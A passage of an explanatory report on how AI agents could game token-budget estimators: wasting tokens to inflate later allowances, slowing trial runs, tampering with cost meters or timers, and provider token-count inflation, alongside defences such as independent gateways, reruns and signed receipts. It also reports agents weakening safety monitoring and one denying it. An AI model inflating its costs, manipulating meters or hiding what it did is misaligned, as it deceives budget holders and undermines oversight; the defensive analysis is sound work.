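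Congress has reduced the number of contracts that need certified data. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 raised the threshold from $2.5 million to $10 million for defence contracts entered into after June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Briefing Papers adds that the higher threshold also applies to subcontracts under the new contracts, while subcontracts under older contracts keep the lower one. The act also exempts companies that do little traditional defence work from providing certified data, unless a senior contracting official decides otherwise.

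These changes reduce paperwork, but officials will have to judge more prices without certified facts from the seller. The same act made permanent a pilot programme that lets officials use actual cost and pricing data from earlier purchases of the same or similar products for some contracts over $50 million. That data doesn't depend on how the contractor describes the new job.

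## How an agent can distort cost records and trial runs

An estimator can check much of what an agent writes about a task by looking at the code, but it is harder to guard against how the agent does the work. Many estimators learn from finished tasks, so an agent that works wastefully raises the estimates for its later tasks. Every entry in the record is still accurate, because the agent did use the tokens.

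No study appears to have tested whether agents waste tokens to get larger budgets later, or slow down a trial run to raise the estimate. The reasons to expect either behavior come from economic theory and from how people act in firms and governments. There is more direct evidence that agents might tamper with cost meters, since they have interfered with monitoring in deployed systems and with timers in experiments.

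### What wasted tokens buy

Suppose every repair needs 3 million tokens. The estimator averages the agent's last five repairs, and the budget holder accepts any request up to 1.9 times that estimate, or 5.7 million tokens. After finishing one repair, the agent uses another 1 million tokens on pointless searches. These searches raise each of the next five estimates by 0.2 million tokens and the largest acceptable request by 0.38 million. Over those five repairs, the agent can request a total of 1.9 million more tokens than it could have without the searches.

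If the agent wastes W tokens and the estimator averages k repairs, the total extra allowance is

k × (tolerance × W/k) = tolerance × W

A longer record doesn't reduce the total extra allowance, because k cancels out. It only spreads that allowance over more repairs, so the agent gains less if it will soon stop working. With a record of 50 repairs and ten repairs left to do, the agent gets back only 0.38 million tokens of allowance for the million it wasted.

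An agent with a use for spare tokens can do much better, because spending the extra allowance raises the record again. This table follows an agent that always requests the largest acceptable amount and uses all of it:

| Repair | Tokens needed | Estimate | Tokens requested and used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | 5.7 million |
| 2 | 3.0 million | 3.5 million | 6.7 million |
| 3 | 3.0 million | 4.3 million | 8.1 million |
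| 4 | 3.0 million | 5.3 million | 10.1 million |
| 5 | 3.0 million | 6.7 million | 12.8 million |
| 6 | 3.0 million | 8.7 million | 16.5 million |

By the sixth repair, the agent gets more than five times what it needs, and none of its requests has failed the check.

Pooling the records of several agents makes waste less rewarding. If ten agents do equal amounts of work and share one record, 1 million wasted tokens still add 1.9 million to later allowances, but the agent that wasted them gets only 0.19 million of that. Pooling does less to stop an agent from diverting tokens to a purpose of its own, because the agent benefits from them before the record changes.

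Agents can also inflate cost records unintentionally. The more expensive models in Bai and colleagues' tests habitually reopened files they had already handled. An estimator that learns from such runs would count the repeated work as part of what the task requires.

### Why saving tokens may not pay

The same arithmetic discourages the agent from saving tokens. If it saves 1 million tokens on one repair, it loses 1.9 million of allowance over the next five. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes using current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. An enterprise that does well is rewarded now but gets a harder target next time, so it may hold back. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies the case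 where the firm knows more than the planner about what it can produce, much as an agent may know more than its budget holder.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in experiments without labour market competition: workers held back output to avoid facing tougher terms later. Competition nearly eliminated these effects, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. A budget holder could try to create similar competition by giving more work to agents that finish it with fewer tokens, but an agent that doesn't care about getting more work would have no reason to respond.

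Deliberate waste is closer to what economists call signal jamming, which means taking hidden actions to change what others learn from the results. The term comes from the title of a 1986 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, Holmstrom models an employee whose future pay depends on how able they seem. Employers see performance but not effort, so the employee works harder to look more able. When an agent's budget follows its recorded costs, the same incentive leads it to waste resources.

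Employers in the model know that the employee is trying to impress them and allow for it, but the employee still can't stop. An estimator would have the same difficulty. Suppose it knows that agents typically use 20% more tokens than they need, so it divides recorded token use by 1.2. If a task needs 3 million tokens, a wasteful agent that uses 3.6 million gets the right estimate, while an honest agent that uses 3 million gets an estimate of 2.5 million. The correction therefore gives honest agents a reason to waste tokens too.

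An agent's incentive to distort its cost record is strongest while the record is short. If the estimator's initial guess is about as uncertain as the recorded cost of a single repair, the first repair counts for half of the next estimate, the second for a third and the twentieth for only 1/21. But when an update to the agent makes the old records useless, the estimator has to start again, and the first new entries count heavily. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in Holmstrom's model and found that its results stayed qualitatively the same.

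### Spending that follows the rules

Employees have already inflated records of AI use. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that Amazon employees ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of token use. Amazon had told them the figures wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers. Both companies soon dropped the tracking, according to Fortune (2026). The Amazon employees wanted a better ranking rather than a larger budget, but an estimator trained on their logs would still have overestimated what the work required.

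Budget rules can also distort spending even when nobody is trying to influence a record. US federal agencies lose money they haven't spent by the end of the fiscal year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that procurement spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. An earlier version (2013) reported that year-end technology projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to get a below-average quality rating.

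One explanation for wasteful spending is that agencies hold money back in case they need it later, then rush to spend what's left on poor projects. This explanation doesn't involve padding, but when an agency spends whatever it has, its total spending reflects the size of its budget rather than its needs.

Letting agencies keep unused money seems to help. The one agency that could carry over technology funds had neither a spike in that spending nor a drop in quality. An agent that could keep unused tokens would likewise have less reason to waste them. But it could save enough for a project nobody approved, so the budget holder would need to limit how many it could keep.

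So far, agents don't generally spend token budgets just because they have them. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested five models on bookkeeping tasks and told them after every step roughly how many tokens they had left. With $50 per task, the models used 64.7% of the budget on average, and the limit constrained at most 16.9% of any model's runs.

In a separate experiment, reported in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent small programs to repair. When they stated a budget of 1,532 tokens but didn't enforce it, the agent used 9,281 tokens per run. With no budget stated, it used 10,088. Neither experiment gave the agents a reason to use more, since their usage didn't affect their later budgets.

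Enforcing a budget changed the record much more than stating it. When Nabi and colleagues enforced the 1,532-token limit, average use fell to 630 tokens and the success rate fell from 73.5% to 53.5%. Nearly half of those runs ended because the agent ran out of budget. An estimator that didn't mark them as unfinished would conclude that the repairs need about a sixteenth of the tokens the agent uses without the limit.

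In that experiment, telling the agent about an enforced limit made no useful difference compared with adding an unrelated sentence to the prompt. But in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a notice about the budget cut the share of runs stopped at the limit from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16.

### When the requester does the trial run

A trial run doesn't rely on the old record, but an agent can gain even more by distorting it. In the earlier example, a trial costing $0.12 led to a prediction of $0.60 for the full job and a budget of $1.14. If the requesting agent runs the trial itself and works slowly enough to make it cost $0.18, the prediction rises to $0.90 and the budget to $1.71. The agent gains $0.57 of budget by wasting $0.06, a gain of 9.5 times the waste. In the moving-average example, the gain was only 1.9 times the waste.

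One slow trial would be hard to notice. If repeated runs typically vary by a factor of 1.34, about one honest run in 12 will cost at least 1.5 times the median. None of the task descriptions tested in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* narrowed that spread. Running more trials with the same agent wouldn't help if it worked slowly in all of them.

The budget holder can instead have another model do the trial. That model gains nothing by working slowly, unless it expects to benefit from the requester's budget, but it may need a very different number of tokens from the requester. The estimator therefore has to convert its result using tasks that both models have done. If the requester used 3 million tokens on those tasks and the other model used 2 million, the estimator would multiply the trial result by 1.5. But if the requester wasted a third of its tokens, the right multiplier is 1, and every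 converted forecast will be 50% too high. The comparison is safer if the budget holder fixed the budgets for those tasks in advance and didn't use the tasks to set later budgets.

A cheaper model may also be unable to do the job. The smaller of the two models that Nabi and colleagues tested solved 11.1% of its repairs without a limit and none with a limit, so its trial runs would mostly measure the cost of failed attempts.

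A fresh copy of the requesting model is more relevant if the budget holder starts it and presents the trial as ordinary work. The copy has the same working habits but isn't told that a budget depends on the result. This works only if the copy can't tell that it is in a trial, or doesn't care about the budget. The trial also won't reveal habitual waste, because the copy will waste tokens in the same way.

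### Whether the meter can be trusted

All these methods assume that resource use is measured correctly. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, token use was the only quantity that the agent software itself recorded. This is convenient for research, but a budget holder shouldn't rely on such a record if the agent can edit the software or its logs.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out real tasks, and that one had then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This case involved safety monitoring, but an agent could also interfere with a cost meter it can access.

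In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a test in which agents write fast code for graphics chips, some agents submitted code that hid work from the timer or changed how it measured time, to make the code look faster than it was. An agent that wants its record to show higher use can simply use more tokens, so tampering is more useful to an agent that wants to hide what it has already used.

The obvious defence is to record usage in a system the agent can't change, such as the gateway that logs every coding-agent call at JetBrains. Someone has to maintain the gateway, and every call must go through it. The records should also cover every resource the agent can use. If they count tokens but not processor time, an agent can lower its recorded usage by moving work from the language model to long-running programs.

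A gateway may still be unable to verify the provider's token count. Many models produce reasoning that the provider bills for but doesn't show to the user. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could add tokens that don't improve the answer. The estimator would then be trained on inflated costs even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

Researchers have proposed audits to detect overstated token counts, but a dishonest provider may be able to evade them. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an auditor that has access to the model and could reliably flag a dishonest provider after about 70 queries. In *Token Inflation* (2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues overstated the total by 50.85% without being flagged, because the audit tests whether many reports are consistent overall, which doesn't guarantee that each one is correct.

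Hoque and colleagues also tested an audit that is itself a cost estimator. It predicts the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and answer, and flags bills that are far from the prediction. The estimator learns from data the provider supplies, and by corrupting a small part of that data, the researchers raised its predictions by an average of 247% in cases they had chosen. Training it on independent data would prevent this, but the provider still writes the answers, and rewriting them at greater length raised the predictions by 30%. These attacks on research methods show how easily a party can influence an estimator that learns from data the party supplies, but they don't show that any commercial provider overcharges.

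More reliable checks tie the token count to the computation. Hoque and colleagues suggest protected hardware that counts the tokens and signs a receipt. This is enough for text the user can see. For hidden reasoning, the receipt must also prove that the model generated the tokens, because a provider could otherwise submit filler to be counted.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that follows each call from the user's authorisation to the bill. The companies that handle a call sign a record when they pass it on. An auditor matches every call the provider accepted to exactly one receipt, checks the usage and charge, and adds up the bill again. In one test, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attacks. With signed receipts, the system added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, and throughput stayed between 94.4% and 107.4% of normal. Full proofs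 that the usage is correct take more computation, but the provider can delay producing them until an audit.

Even perfectly accurate billing doesn't reveal waste. Du and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can stay within its authorised limits and pay the right price for calls it didn't need.

### Finding out what the work needs

To detect waste, the estimator needs evidence from a source other than the agent it is checking, and records from other models can provide it. In *APEX-Accounting*, with $50 available per task, Claude Fable 5 spent an average of $32.36 and Muse Spark 1.1 spent $5.25, yet their average scores were within four percentage points of each other. An estimator that saw only Claude's runs might conclude that such tasks cost about $32 each. The gap doesn't prove that Claude was padding or could do the same work for $5, because models have different real needs. For the same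 reason, a single estimate pooled across models will be too generous for some and too tight for others.

Pooling is much weaker when all the agents are copies of one model. The copies probably share the same wasteful habits, so none of their records shows what a more efficient run would use. Pooling may also stop deterring deliberate waste. If all ten copies respond to the budget rule by wasting 1 million tokens each, every copy gains 1.9 million tokens of later allowance, just as it would with a record of its own. The deterrent also fails if one copy values the others' budgets as much as its own. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility for token budgets. The safe course is to count all the copies as one source, however many runs they contribute, and compare that source with other models.

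Medians are another partial defence. In the invented record of 20 repairs, the average was 3.34 million tokens and the median 2.5 million. If the agent wastes 20 million tokens on a single repair, the average rises by 1 million, but the median rises to 2.7 million at most. However, spreading waste over several repairs can move the median more than the average. Five of the repairs used between 1.9 and 2.5 million tokens. Raising each of them to 3.9 million would take 8.6 million tokens in total, and would raise the median by 56%, to 3.9 million, but the average by only 13%. An estimator is therefore harder to fool if it checks both figures.

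The budget holder can test the agent's work directly by picking, say, 5% of finished tasks at random and having a different model repeat them from the same starting point. Over 400 tasks, that gives 20 pairs of runs. If the two models' costs on a task typically differ by a factor of 1.7 even when neither inflates its use, the average difference over 20 pairs is uncertain by a factor of only about 1.13. An agent that used 50% more than usual on every task would then stand out, provided that the estimator has a reliable figure for the normal difference between the models.

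These reruns add roughly 5% to the token bill, and they can easily miss waste concentrated in a few tasks. The budget holder can also rerun the most expensive tasks, since those affect an average most. Reruns require a copy of the code saved before the work began, and they aren't suitable for tasks that send messages or buy things.

The successful run that used the fewest tokens can serve as a benchmark of efficient work, but some runs use few tokens by luck. With the usual variation between runs, the lowest of four will typically use about a quarter fewer tokens than the median. A budget set at that level would leave an honest agent short of tokens on most runs, so the estimator should set the budget higher and use the lowest run to judge how much of the recorded token use may be waste.

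For some computing jobs, an estimator can calculate a minimum without using any past runs. *SOL-ExecBench* derives one from the amount of arithmetic a program must do and the amount of data it must move:

minimum time = the larger of (operations / chip speed) and (bytes / memory bandwidth)

For one small calculation on a B200 chip, the minimum time was 0.06 milliseconds. If an agent requests ten times the minimum for a job like this, the budget holder has good reason to ask why. A measured time below the minimum suggests a mistake in calculating the minimum or a manipulated timer, so *SOL-ExecBench* treats it as a reason to inspect both. Real programs may be unable to reach the minimum, for instance because the chip slows down when it gets hot. There is no comparable formula for software repairs, since nobody can calculate in advance how much searching it takes to find a bug.
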